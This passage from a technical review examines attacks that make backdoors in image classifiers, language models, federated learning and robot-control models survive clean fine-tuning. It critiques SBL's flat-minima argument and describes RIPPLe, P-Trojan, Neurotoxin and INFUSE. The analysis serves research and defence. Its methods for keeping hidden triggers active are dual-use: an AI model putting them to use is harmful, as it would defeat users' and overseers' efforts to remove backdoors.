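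The attacker and defender also used SAM with the same radius, 0.05, so the attacker's training in effect simulated the defender's optimiser as well as the defender's data. No experiment tested FT-SAM with a larger radius or another flatness-seeking defence, such as natural gradient fine-tuning.

Protection against forgetting contributes less than its role in the method suggests. With SAM and a low learning rate, the naive version kept 100% on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, so EWC, anchoring and A-GEM could not improve on it. Their effect is easier to see on ImageNet-10, where the naive version lost some of its backdoor. Averaged over the three triggers and four defences there, each form of protection raised the final ASR by 10 to 12 points over the naive version. EWC did better than the naive version in all 12 comparisons, though by less than two points in two of them.

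### The learning rate of the second step

The learning rate the attacker chooses for the second step can determine whether the backdoor exists at all. Pham and colleagues varied this rate for BadNets on CIFAR-10, starting from a first-step network with an ASR of 100%. They then fine-tuned the result at a learning rate of 0.01, as a defender would.

| Second-step rate | Version | Clean accuracy after second step | ASR after second step | ASR after the defence |
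|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 to 0.005 | Naive | 91.2% to 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0005 to 0.005 | EWC | 91.3% to 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | Naive | 89.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.01 | EWC | 85.3% | 82.1% | 79.9% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the naive second step removed most of the backdoor before the defender acted. The first step had used SAM, so SAM alone didn't protect the backdoor from fine-tuning at this rate. After a second step at 0.005 or below, however, the defender could fine-tune at 0.01 without lowering the ASR. The low-rate phase apparently made the backdoor resistant to a rate that would otherwise have removed most of it.

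The two cases differ in the amount of training as well as in their order. The attacker's second step ran for 100 epochs on 5,000 images, four times as much training as the defender's 50 epochs on 2,500. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues extended the defender's fine-tuning to 200 epochs, which on CIFAR-10 equals the amount of training in the second step. The ASR of the BadNets backdoor stayed at 100% throughout, on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and with two network designs. The paper gives no learning rate for this test, so the result is conclusive only if the rate was 0.01.

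EWC kept much of the backdoor even with a second step at 0.01, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 85.3%. A customer comparing models might reject it for that reason alone. The defender's fine-tuning then raised clean accuracy to 89.4% and barely weakened the backdoor.

The experiments lack an important control, which is conventional training on mixed data followed by another 100 epochs on mixed data at the low rate. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training is ordinary practice and usually lets a network settle further into a minimum. The conventional networks show signs of not having settled. On GTSRB, fine-tuning the conventional BadNets network on fewer than 2,000 images at a learning rate of 0.005 raised its clean accuracy from 96.6% to 97.3%, while the SBL network started at 98.1% and didn't improve. A network that hasn't settled has a larger gradient on clean data, so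 some of SBL's advantage may come from the conventional networks' unfinished training rather than from anything specific to backdoors.

### Fewer poisoned images and other networks

Pham and colleagues also tested BadNets with the share of poisoned data reduced to 5% and 1%. The SBL backdoor kept an ASR of at least 99.8% after every defence they tried. At 1% on CIFAR-10, the conventional network had an ASR of only 75% before any defence and 3% after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01.

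This seems to conflict with the results of Min and colleagues, whose conventional BadNets backdoor kept 99.8% after fine-tuning at the same 1% poisoning rate. Their network had presumably learned the trigger more thoroughly, and they fine-tuned it with different settings. An attacker who poisons 1% of the data may therefore not need SBL to make a backdoor survive plain fine-tuning. Comparing SBL with a baseline that had learned only three-quarters of its backdoor makes SBL look better than comparing it with a well-trained baseline would.

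The attacker also used SBL with EWC on two other networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20. VGG-16 kept an ASR of at least 99.9% on both datasets. On ResNet-20, a lightweight network, the ASR of the SIG backdoor on CIFAR-10 fell from 99% to 89% after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01. This is the largest loss outside ImageNet-10 for a version of SBL with SAM and a low second-step learning rate. A smaller network may have less room to keep the backdoor separate from the clean task, but one run per trigger isn't enough to establish that.

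The defences were also less dependable on these networks. The conventional Blended backdoor in ResNet-20 on GTSRB kept 74% after NAD and 86% after FT-SAM, and the conventional SIG backdoor in VGG-16 kept 64% after FT-SAM. On the main network, the same defences had reduced both backdoors to below 10%. FT-SAM is often a strong defence, but a backdoor can survive it without special training.

Pruning was the only test that did not involve fine-tuning. Pham and colleagues deleted filters one at a time from the last layers of BadNets networks and plotted clean accuracy and ASR. They found the SBL backdoors generally more resistant than conventional ones and attribute this to SAM, which trains a network to tolerate small changes in its weights. They left out the fine-tuning step that completes the older fine-pruning defence.

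### What the plots measure

To explain the results, Pham and colleagues plotted the size of the clean gradient during the defender's fine-tuning at 0.01. Early on, it was much larger for conventional networks than for SBL networks on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. This directly supports one part of their explanation, that the second step leaves only a small gradient for clean fine-tuning to follow.

The gradient plots are not evidence about flatness, because a gradient measures slope, not curvature. The paper reports no Hessian eigenvalues for the backdoor loss or the clean loss. The gradient was small partly because the attacker and defender drew their images from the same dataset. A user who adapts the network to a new task would start with a larger gradient.

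A second set of plots follows the straight line between the released network $\theta_1$ and its fine-tuned version $\theta_F$:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_F, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

For conventional networks, the clean loss barely changes along this line, while the backdoor loss rises gradually and the ASR falls to nearly zero. For SBL networks, the backdoor loss stays low and the ASR stays high throughout. Pham and colleagues conclude that the SBL network is trapped in a backdoored region.

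The endpoints alone would give most of this picture, since the results tables already show that the backdoor is still present at $\theta_F$. The line adds that there is no barrier in between. It doesn't reveal how wide the region is, because $t$ runs from 0 to 1 whether the fine-tuned weights are close or far away. If $D$ is the distance between the two networks and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the backdoor loss along the line, then near a minimum the loss rises by about

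$$\tfrac12\,\kappa\,D^2\,t^2$$

A nearly level plot could therefore mean that the region is flat or that the weights hardly moved. With a curvature of 10 and a distance of 0.03, the rise at $t=1$ is 0.0045, the same as with a curvature of 0.1 and a distance of 0.3. The gradient plots make a short distance plausible, but the paper doesn't report $D$.

Extending the line past $\theta_F$, as Wei and colleagues did for conventional backdoors, would have been more informative. Nobody seems to have published that measurement for an SBL network.

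### Defences that SBL has not faced

Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort methods for cleaning a finished network into three groups. The first reconstructs the trigger and then trains the network to ignore it. The second finds the neurons or weights responsible for the backdoor and removes them. The third, adversarial unlearning, finds small changes to clean images that make the network answer wrongly, then trains it to answer correctly on the changed images. Pham and colleagues tested simple pruning from the second group and nothing from the other two.

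They argue that SBL only adds durability to an existing attack, so the attack should do as well against other defences as it did before. If so, BadNets with SBL would still be vulnerable to methods that reconstruct triggers, which easily detect a trigger that is the same on every image. These methods also train the network directly against the backdoor, or against something close to it, and an SBL network's small gradient on clean data doesn't protect the backdoor from that training.

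The tests also omit stronger forms of fine-tuning. Feature shift tuning first replaces the final layer with random weights, which raises the clean loss again and undoes much of the attacker's preparation. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), it reduced every attack except the paper's own to a single-digit ASR, using a clean set 2% as large as the poisoned dataset. It would be an obvious next test for SBL. So would super-fine-tuning, whose learning rate rises to 0.1, ten times the highest rate used on the SBL networks.

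Another approach would move the network out of its loss basin. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, note that repairing a network along a curve connecting it to its fine-tuned version works badly if both lie in the same basin, as the SBL interpolation plots suggest they do. Peng and Yang's defence reorders the neurons in a copy of the network, which leaves every output unchanged but puts the copy in a different basin. It then trains a curve between the original and the copy on clean images. Networks along this curve should have a higher backdoor loss, and the defender doesn't depend on the clean gradient to leave the original basin.

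ResNet and VGG are both convolutional networks, and none of the SBL experiments used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies a backdoor written directly into a network's fully connected layers. Fine-tuning those layers on about 500 CIFAR-10 images reduced the ASR from 93.5% to 40.3% in a ResNet-18, while the ASR in a vision transformer stayed above 99%. On GTSRB, the ASR fell from 71% to 56% in the transformer and from 75% to 5% in a simple convolutional network. These results show that durability can vary widely with the network and the dataset, but the figures can't be carried over to SBL, because its backdoor is spread through training rather than inserted by hand.

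There appears to be no published replication or re-test of SBL on image classifiers from 2025 or 2026, although Pham and colleagues released their code. Later researchers have cited the work for its ideas. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) cite it when they argue that a stealthy backdoor must lie mostly in directions where the weights can change without affecting clean predictions. They tested this prediction in their own toy model. The SBL experiments can't confirm it for full-sized networks because they didn't measure which directions in parameter space the backdoor depended on.

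## Does the mathematical argument for flat minima hold?

Pham and colleagues back up their experiments with a short derivation of why a backdoor in a flat region should survive clean fine-tuning. Research on continual learning supports its main idea, but the derivation has several gaps. Some are easy to close, while others need measurements the paper doesn't include.

### The argument step by step

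Pham and colleagues start from the loss on the attacker's mixed data $D_0$, which they call the backdoor loss. Write $L_0$ for this loss, $\theta_1$ for the released weights, $\theta_F$ for the weights after the victim's fine-tuning, and $\Delta = \theta_F - \theta_1$ for the movement between them. A second-order expansion gives

$$L_0(\theta_F) - L_0(\theta_1) \approx \nabla L_0(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

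where $H$ is the Hessian of $L_0$ at $\theta_1$. If the released model sits at a minimum of $L_0$, the first term is zero. That leaves the limit that applies at any minimum,

$$L_0(\theta_F) - L_0(\theta_1) \le \tfrac12\,\lambda\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

with $\lambda$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$.

Pham and colleagues then argue that both factors are tiny. SAM, the optimiser used in the first step to find flat minima, brings $\lambda$ close to zero. The clean training in the second step leaves the victim with such small gradients that $\Delta$ is short. The loss therefore hardly rises, and the backdoor survives. They apply the same inequality to the attacker's second step, where the low learning rate keeps the weights from moving far.

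### The bound's origin in continual learning

The inequality comes from Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, who used it for ordinary tasks in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020). They define forgetting as the rise in the first task's loss after the network trains on a second. They wanted to know why forgetting falls with some common training choices: small batches, a high learning rate that later decays, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They call training with these choices "stable" and training without them "plastic". In one experiment, they trained a small network on two digit-recognition tasks with differently scrambled pixels, using every combination of the two regimes. The figures are averages over five runs.

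| First task | Second task | Largest eigenvalue after first task | Distance moved in second task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 2.19 | 73.1 | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 2.21 | 174.4 | 4.77 |
| Plastic | Stable | 7.72 | 74.7 | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 7.73 | 178.4 | 19.37 |

The first regime determines the curvature and the second determines nearly all of the distance moved, so the design separates the two factors in the bound. At similar distances, forgetting was 4 to 8 times as high when curvature was 3.5 times as high. At similar curvatures, forgetting was 1.6 to 3 times as high when the distance was 2.4 times as long. The formula squares the distance, so it predicts a factor of 5.7. Curvature therefore mattered at least as much as the formula suggests, and distance mattered less.

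However, the bound is nearly useless as a numerical limit. With the table's figures, it is between 1,700 and 7,000 times the measured forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected it to be loose because it is exact only when the weights move along the single most curved direction, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions. They also acknowledge that their training choices may reduce forgetting for reasons other than flatness.

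Their stable regime also beat methods designed to protect old tasks. After 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, average accuracy was 59.9% with stable training alone, 42.7% with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 50.7% with A-GEM. On rotated digits, adding the stable regime raised EWC's accuracy by 13 percentage points and A-GEM's by 16. Similarly, in the sequential backdoor learning (SBL) experiments, adding SAM usually helped more than adding either form of protection.

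### Later evidence that flat minima forget less

The strongest recent evidence comes from language models. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with either SAM or a standard optimiser. They then fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared models that had learned the new data equally well. After one 60-million-parameter model learned to write code, its loss on general text was about 0.1 higher if it had been pretrained with SAM and 0.5 higher if it had not. In a one-billion-parameter model, using SAM only late in training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Matching the models on the new task rules out that flat models forget less only because they learn less, but their weights may still have moved different distances.

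Two other studies report correlations between curvature and forgetting. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) examines language models that learn safety and capability tasks in sequence. Differences in the largest eigenvalue accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting between tasks, although each eigenvalue came from only 50 training examples. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes the bound as vacuous when the weights can move arbitrarily far, but reports a clear correlation across network sizes and training regimes. The link therefore seems to hold in more settings than the derivation does.

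The gains can be small, however. In *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2024) extended SAM's objective with a penalty on the steepest slope near the current weights. Across seven continual-learning methods, average accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. For the one method where they measured curvature, the largest eigenvalue late in training fell from 21.1 to 6.3, but average accuracy rose only from 69.8% to 69.9%. In a comparison of three methods, C-Flat improved accuracy on both new and old tasks, so part of its benefit is better learning in general. A successor, *C-Flat++* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), needs less computation because it seeks flatness selectively.

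### The gradient at the released weights

The first gap in the argument for backdoors is the assumption that the gradient term is zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues expand the old task's loss around the point where training on that task ended, so the assumption is reasonable there. Pham and colleagues expand $L_0$ around $\theta_1$, where the attacker has just finished minimising a different loss, the one on clean images. Minimising that loss does not force the gradient on triggered images to be zero.

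A leftover slope matters most for short movements, because its effect grows with the distance, while that of curvature grows with the distance squared. With a slope of 0.5, a curvature of 1 and a movement of 0.1, the slope can add 0.05 to the loss and the curvature only 0.005. In the two-weight toy model, the naive second step ends on such a slope. Fine-tuning on the victim's slightly different data then raises the backdoor loss by $0.0088\lambda$, more than twice the inequality's limit of $0.004\lambda$.

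There is a good reply. A loss that is never negative cannot be very low, flat and steep at the same time, since a step downhill would then take it below zero. Write $L_b$ for the loss on triggered images alone, with the attacker's label, and suppose its curvature nowhere in the neighbourhood exceeds $\beta$. Its slope is then at most $\sqrt{2\beta L_b}$, and including this in the expansion gives

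$$\sqrt{L_b(\theta_F)} \;\le\; \sqrt{L_b(\theta_1)} + \sqrt{\beta/2}\;\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

This version requires the backdoor loss to be low at the released model, but the model doesn't have to be at a minimum. The attacker can check this loss, and Pham and colleagues' interpolation plots show that it is low. But the curvature must stay low throughout the neighbourhood, not just at one point.

### From a small loss to a working backdoor

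The average loss on triggered images, $L_b$, limits how far the attack success rate (ASR) can fall, although a small rise in loss can still change the ASR. The network predicts the attacker's class whenever it gives that class a probability above one half, so every failure has a loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The share of failures therefore cannot exceed $L_b/0.69$. An average backdoor loss of 0.01, for example, guarantees an ASR above 98%.

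The guarantee no longer holds when the loss is averaged over clean and triggered images together, as it is in Pham and colleagues' derivation. Only about a tenth of the images in $D_0$ carry the trigger, so $L_0$ could be 0.07 while the backdoor loss is 0.7, which is high enough that every triggered image could fail. The loss on the clean images could also fall during fine-tuning and partly offset a rise in the backdoor loss. An attacker or researcher who has the trigger can avoid these problems by computing the two losses separately, as Pham and colleagues do in their plots.

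The ASR can also stay at 100% while the loss rises substantially, so a backdoor can seem damaged by the bound but intact by the ASR. Both measures are useful because a second round of fine-tuning might finish removing the backdoor.

### Is the released model flat?

Pham and colleagues infer that $\lambda$ is close to zero from their use of SAM, but they report no Hessian eigenvalue to confirm it. SAM tends to lower curvature, but not necessarily to near zero. Bian and colleagues flattened a network with their stronger method, and it still had an eigenvalue of 6.3. With that curvature, moving the weights a distance of 1 could raise the loss by about 3. Bian and colleagues also note that SAM can select the sharper of two minima, because its objective depends on the highest loss nearby, not on curvature itself.

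The order of SBL's two steps is another problem, because it uses SAM first and ordinary gradient descent afterwards. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, switched between these optimisers at different points while training image classifiers. Using SAM for only the last few epochs made a network about as flat as using it throughout did, while using it only early on barely affected the final sharpness. If the same holds for SBL, the second step may undo much of the flattening.

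The low learning rate of the second step may add to this. Watts and colleagues draw on earlier work which found that gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ tends to keep the largest eigenvalue near $2/\alpha$, because it becomes unstable where the loss is sharper. This ceiling is 200 at SBL's first learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at its second rate of 0.001. It is only a rough guide for training on small batches, but Watts and colleagues also found that models forgot more after a longer final phase of falling learning rates. The ceiling applies to the loss the optimiser minimises, which in the second step is mainly the clean loss, so it does not limit the curvature of the backdoor loss.

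In SBL's favour, its second step may be too short for the weights to leave the flat region. It runs for 100 epochs on 5,000 images, equivalent to fewer than 12 passes over the first step's 42,500 images, at a tenth of the learning rate. The ablations also suggest that some effect of SAM lasts, because the backdoor survived in networks trained with SAM in the first step, under defences that removed most of it from networks trained without SAM. Flatness is the obvious explanation, but SAM could also have left smaller weights or a smaller clean gradient.

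*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), an older attack, provides the kind of measurement that SBL lacks. It targets federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending in updates. The attacker takes part for a while and then leaves. The researchers counted how many more rounds of honest training the hidden behaviour survived, and computed the curvature of the backdoor loss itself. On CIFAR-10, where the hidden behaviour was a wrong label for images of one class, the largest eigenvalue was 210 instead of the 899 produced by a standard attack, and the behaviour lasted 405 rounds instead of 116. On a collection of tweets, the eigenvalue was 0.002 instead of 0.004, and the behaviour lasted 416 rounds instead of 278.

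This fits the argument for flatness, but *Neurotoxin* also keeps the attacker's updates away from the parameters that honest devices change most, which could make the backdoor last longer even if the curvature stayed the same.

### The victim decides how far the weights move

Pham and colleagues conclude from the inequality that "there is only a tiny change in the model's parameters" during fine-tuning. This reverses the logic, because the inequality limits the loss that results from a given movement of the parameters. It is equally compatible with the parameters moving a long way through a flat region.

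A separate inequality limits the movement. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, ordinary gradient descent gives

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \alpha \sum_t \lVert g_t\rVert$$

For example, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 with an average gradient of size 0.1 can move the weights a distance of at most 1. If the learning rate rises tenfold and the gradients stay the same size, that limit rises tenfold and the limit on the rise in loss grows a hundredfold.

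The attacker can influence only the gradients, and only on data similar to the attacker's own. The victim can choose a higher learning rate, train for longer, fine-tune on a different task or change the objective, as feature shift tuning does. Mirzadeh and colleagues made the general point in their original paper that low curvature may not prevent forgetting if the displacement is large.

In SBL's experiments, a naive second step at a learning rate of 0.01 removed most of the backdoor despite SAM, but after a gentler second step the backdoor survived even 200 epochs of the victim's fine-tuning. That is four times as many steps as in the main tests, which could in principle raise the limit on the loss sixteenfold. In practice, fine-tuning may soon reach a nearby minimum of the clean loss and then hardly move. The small gradients that Pham and colleagues plotted are consistent with this.

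### Telling flatness from small gradients

The ablations cannot show whether SBL's durability comes from a flat backdoor loss or from a small clean gradient, because SAM may affect both. Smoothing the mixed loss can lower the curvature of the backdoor loss and also shrink the clean gradient in the surrounding region.

Researchers could separate the two by measuring the distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ and the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues define the latter as

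$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

Here $H$ should be the Hessian of the loss on triggered images alone. Apart from any remaining first-order term, the damage is about $\tfrac12\kappa\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. If an SBL network moved a tenth as far as a conventional one but had the same $\kappa$, small gradients would explain the whole hundredfold difference in damage. If both moved equally far and $\kappa$ was a hundred times smaller for SBL, flatness in that direction would explain it. Measuring $\kappa$ along a fixed direction at $\theta_0$ (the weights after the first step) and at $\theta_1$ would show whether the flatness from the first step survives the second.

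A more direct test would fine-tune both networks until their weights had moved the same distance, and then compare their backdoor losses. The distance should be relative to the size of the weights, because rescaling a network changes the absolute distance. If SBL's advantage disappeared, that would mean it came from small gradients. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task would also be useful, because the attacker's rehearsal would no longer ensure a small gradient.

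Such measurements might also give a small $\kappa$ and a large $\lambda$. The backdoor loss would then be sharp in some directions, but clean fine-tuning would hardly move the weights along them. The backdoor could therefore survive fine-tuning without being in a flat minimum.

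## Durability without flat minima: aligned gradients and rarely changed parameters

A backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning even if the model's weights are not in a flat minimum. Clean training may move the weights in a direction that also lowers the backdoor's loss, or it may barely change the weights that the backdoor depends on. Attackers have tried to create both conditions, in language models, robots and federated learning.

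### When a clean step helps the backdoor

One clean training step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the backdoor loss by about $-\alpha\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c$, according to the first-order rule introduced earlier, which leaves out terms in $\alpha^2$ and higher. Suppose the clean gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the learning rate is 0.01, so the step is $(-0.02, -0.01)$. If the backdoor gradient is $(1, 1)$, the inner product is 3 and the backdoor loss falls by 0.03. If it is $(-1, 1)$, the inner product is $-1$ and the backdoor loss rises by 0.01. If it is $(1, -2)$, the inner product is 0 and, to this approximation, the backdoor loss does not change.

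Gradient agreement is the degree to which a step that lowers the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss. Researchers usually measure it with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which runs from $-1$ (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The cosine leaves out the gradients' lengths, which also affect how much the step changes the backdoor loss.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built an attack called RIPPLe on this rule. Their attacker publishes a copy of BERT, an early language model that users fine-tune into text classifiers. Ideally the attacker would minimise the backdoor loss that remains after the victim's training, but that means solving the victim's whole training problem at every step of the attacker's own. RIPPLe looks only at the victim's first step and minimises

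$$L_b(\theta) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; -\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero whenever the inner product is zero or positive, so RIPPLe accepts gradients that agree and gradients that are orthogonal, and discourages only conflict. An attacker without the victim's data computes $\nabla L_c$ on a similar public dataset.

In the main test, the victim trained the model to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. When the attacker had prepared the model on a different set of film reviews, from IMDb, a conventional backdoor kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 14.5% and RIPPLe kept 99.8%. When the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews, the conventional backdoor survived at 100% anyway. Kurita and colleagues then gave the victim a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which made the differences clearer:

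| Attacker's data | Conventional | Penalty only | Embedding surgery only | Penalty and surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own | 39.5% | 50.5% | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| IMDb | 10.3% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 52.8% |
| Yelp | 25.5% | 14.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| Amazon | 14.7% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

The "surgery only" column adds the surgery to conventional backdoor training. With Yelp and Amazon data, the penalty alone did worse than conventional training. This isn't surprising, because the penalty controls the inner product only at the released weights. A higher learning rate moves the model further from those weights and makes the neglected $\alpha^2$ term larger. Kurita and colleagues suggest defending against the attack by fine-tuning at close to the highest learning rate the model can tolerate. For a model without a backdoor, the harsher settings lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%.

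Embedding surgery relies on parameters that fine-tuning rarely changes. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary, and a batch of text that doesn't contain a word gives that word's vector no gradient. The attacker picks rare words as triggers and, before training, replaces their vectors with the average vector of ten strongly positive words. Clean fine-tuning hardly changes the new vectors because the trigger words seldom appear in its data. The most durable version of RIPPLe already combined embedding surgery with gradient agreement.

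Neither the penalty nor the surgery worked well against a spam filter. When the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's data, the penalty alone gave an ASR of 0.4%, and adding the surgery raised it to 58%. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains so many obvious signs of spam that one trigger can't outweigh them.

### Choosing the trigger for agreement

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Trojan, which searches for a better trigger, whereas RIPPLe keeps the trigger fixed and adjusts the weights. P-Trojan looks for the sequence of tokens (the units in which a language model reads text) whose backdoor gradient has the highest cosine similarity with the clean gradient. The attacker then trains the model as usual on clean and poisoned examples. To keep the search manageable, the formula compares gradients with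 respect to the outputs of the last layer, which have far fewer dimensions than the model's weights. The models tested had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the backdoor made them refuse to answer.

Cui and colleagues compared a conventional trigger with an optimised one. The conventional trigger had a cosine of 0.20, and clean fine-tuning cut its ASR from 100% to 70%. The optimised trigger had a cosine of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. These are only two data points, and the first doesn't fit the first-order rule, which predicts that clean training slightly strengthens a backdoor with a small positive cosine. Cui and colleagues describe the two tasks as conflicting, but a conflict would need a negative cosine. The backdoor may have weakened because agreement at the last layer doesn't reflect agreement in the weights, or because curvature outweighed a weak first-order benefit. The cosine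 of 0.20 is also close to the 0.19 (an angle of 79°) that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured for BadNets in image classifiers.

A second, more persuasive comparison is with a trigger that Cui and colleagues optimised only to produce the attacker's answer, without regard to clean gradients. Both optimised triggers began with an ASR of 100% in all three models. After clean fine-tuning on the poisoned task, P-Trojan's ASR was still 100% in all three, while the other trigger's had fallen to 91%, 77% and 4%. Optimising a trigger for attack success was evidently not enough to make it durable, but the paper doesn't report the second trigger's gradient cosine, so it doesn't confirm that gradient agreement explains the difference.

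Another problem is that an optimised trigger can turn into adversarial noise, which fools even a model without a backdoor. Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024) ran into this with image models in *Attack On Prompt*. Such a trigger would survive fine-tuning because the model stores nothing for fine-tuning to remove. Cui and colleagues don't report the ASR of their trigger on a clean model, but adversarial noise is probably not the main explanation for their trigger's durability. Of the two triggers, the one optimised directly for the attacker's answer was more likely to act as adversarial noise, and it faded.

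### How a user's care for old skills protects the backdoor

After the clean fine-tuning on film reviews, Cui and colleagues trained the models on two unrelated tasks, mathematics problems and short programs. Users who do this often want to keep the earlier skill, and can replay examples from the old task or freeze some of the weights. These are the results for the largest model:

| Training on the new tasks | ASR | Review accuracy | Mathematics | Programming |
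|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no old data | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

The replayed reviews were all clean, yet they kept the backdoor at full strength. The first-order rule offers a reason. With replay, each step follows the sum of the new task's gradient and the old task's, so the backdoor loss changes by

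$$-\alpha\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{new}}\cdot\nabla L_b + \nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_b\big)$$

If the first product is $-0.3$ and the second is $0.5$, training on the new task alone would weaken the backdoor, but the combined step strengthens it. Freezing is easier to explain, since it stops some of the weights from changing.

This finding also qualifies the paper's main claim. Cui and colleagues measured the 99% to 100% persistence after unrelated tasks in runs with replay, where the user kept training on the task the attacker had poisoned. Without replay, the backdoor lost a third of its success rate. It was still durable compared with conventional backdoors, but its durability depends partly on how the user continues training.

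### The theorem behind P-Trojan

Cui and colleagues support the method with a theorem and a corollary. The theorem bounds the gap between the two losses. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients, then for some constants $\beta$ and $\eta$,

$$|L_b - L_c| \le \beta\eta\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\varphi}$$

When the gradients point in exactly the same direction, the right-hand side is zero, so the losses would have to be equal. An ordinary two-class classifier is a counterexample. The gradient with respect to its last-layer features is $-(1-p)\,(w_1 - w_2)$, where $p$ is the probability of the desired class and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weight vectors of the desired class and the other class. Its direction doesn't depend on $p$. Suppose a clean input and a triggered input have the same desired class, and the classifier gives that class a probability of 99% on the clean input and 50% on the triggered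 one. The cosine between the gradients is exactly 1, but the losses are 0.01 and 0.69. Parallel gradients therefore show that the two losses fall together, but either loss can still be high.

The corollary is about fine-tuning. It assumes that the clean loss does not rise and that the weights move a distance of at most $\Delta$, and concludes that

$$L_b(\theta + d) \le L_b(\theta) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G\cos\varphi$$

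Here $G$ is an upper limit on the length of the gradients and $\upsilon$ is an unspecified positive constant. The first assumption is too weak, because many parameter changes lower the clean loss without following its gradient. For example, if the clean gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the backdoor gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$, their cosine is 0.6, the value P-Trojan achieved. The parameter change $(-0.01, 0.03)$ then lowers the clean loss by 0.01 but raises the backdoor loss by 0.018. Training on mathematics or programming could easily change a model's parameters in this way, since its updates don't have to follow the gradient for film reviews.

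The last term also uses upper limits where it needs actual values. Once a model has learned its backdoor well, $\nabla L_b$ is close to zero, so agreement between the gradients has little effect, but the formula still uses the full $G$. The attacker also chooses the trigger on the pretrained model, and planting the backdoor then changes both gradients. Finally, with perfectly parallel gradients, the inequality guarantees that the backdoor loss cannot rise only if $\Delta$ is at most $2\upsilon G/\beta$, because the squared term dominates over longer distances. Cui and colleagues draw the conclusion without this condition. The experiments are therefore better evidence for P-Trojan than the proof is.

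### Weights that honest training leaves alone

Zhang and colleagues, whose *Neurotoxin* attack on federated learning produced the curvature measurements described earlier, explain why backdoors vanish after the attacker leaves by considering an attacker who has changed a single weight. If honest devices use that weight for their own task, any round of training may undo the change. If the change has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has an 8% chance of lasting 50 rounds. With a 99% chance per round, it has a 61% chance of lasting that long.

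A few coordinates account for most of a typical gradient's norm, so a backdoor is much safer in some weights than in others. Neurotoxin uses the previous round's combined update to predict which weights honest devices will change most, and restricts the attacker's changes to the others. The attacker can avoid only so many weights, because a backdoor confined to too few becomes hard to learn.

Zhang and colleagues treat a backdoor's lifespan as over when its success rate falls below 50%. In one test on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments, Neurotoxin extended the lifespan from 11 rounds to 67. The gain was larger for triggers that honest users often type. The lifespan rose from 78 rounds to 123 with a three-word trigger, and from 32 to 122 with a single common word. Training on honest users' text constantly updates a common word's vector, which quickly overwrites a conventional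 backdoor attached to that word.

Neurotoxin's advantage shrinks when something also changes the weights that training rarely updates. In one experiment, the server added a little random noise to every weight, as some systems do for privacy. The lifespan of a conventional backdoor fell from 17 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. Neurotoxin still lasted longer, but it lost a larger share of its lifespan because its weights had barely changed without the noise.

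### Robot-control models

The same idea works for whole modules. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot's movements based on camera images and an instruction in everyday language. They fine-tuned a clean model for several tasks and compared the weights before and after. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's joint positions and produce its movements. Their attack, INFUSE, trains the backdoor into the stable parts and freezes the rest.

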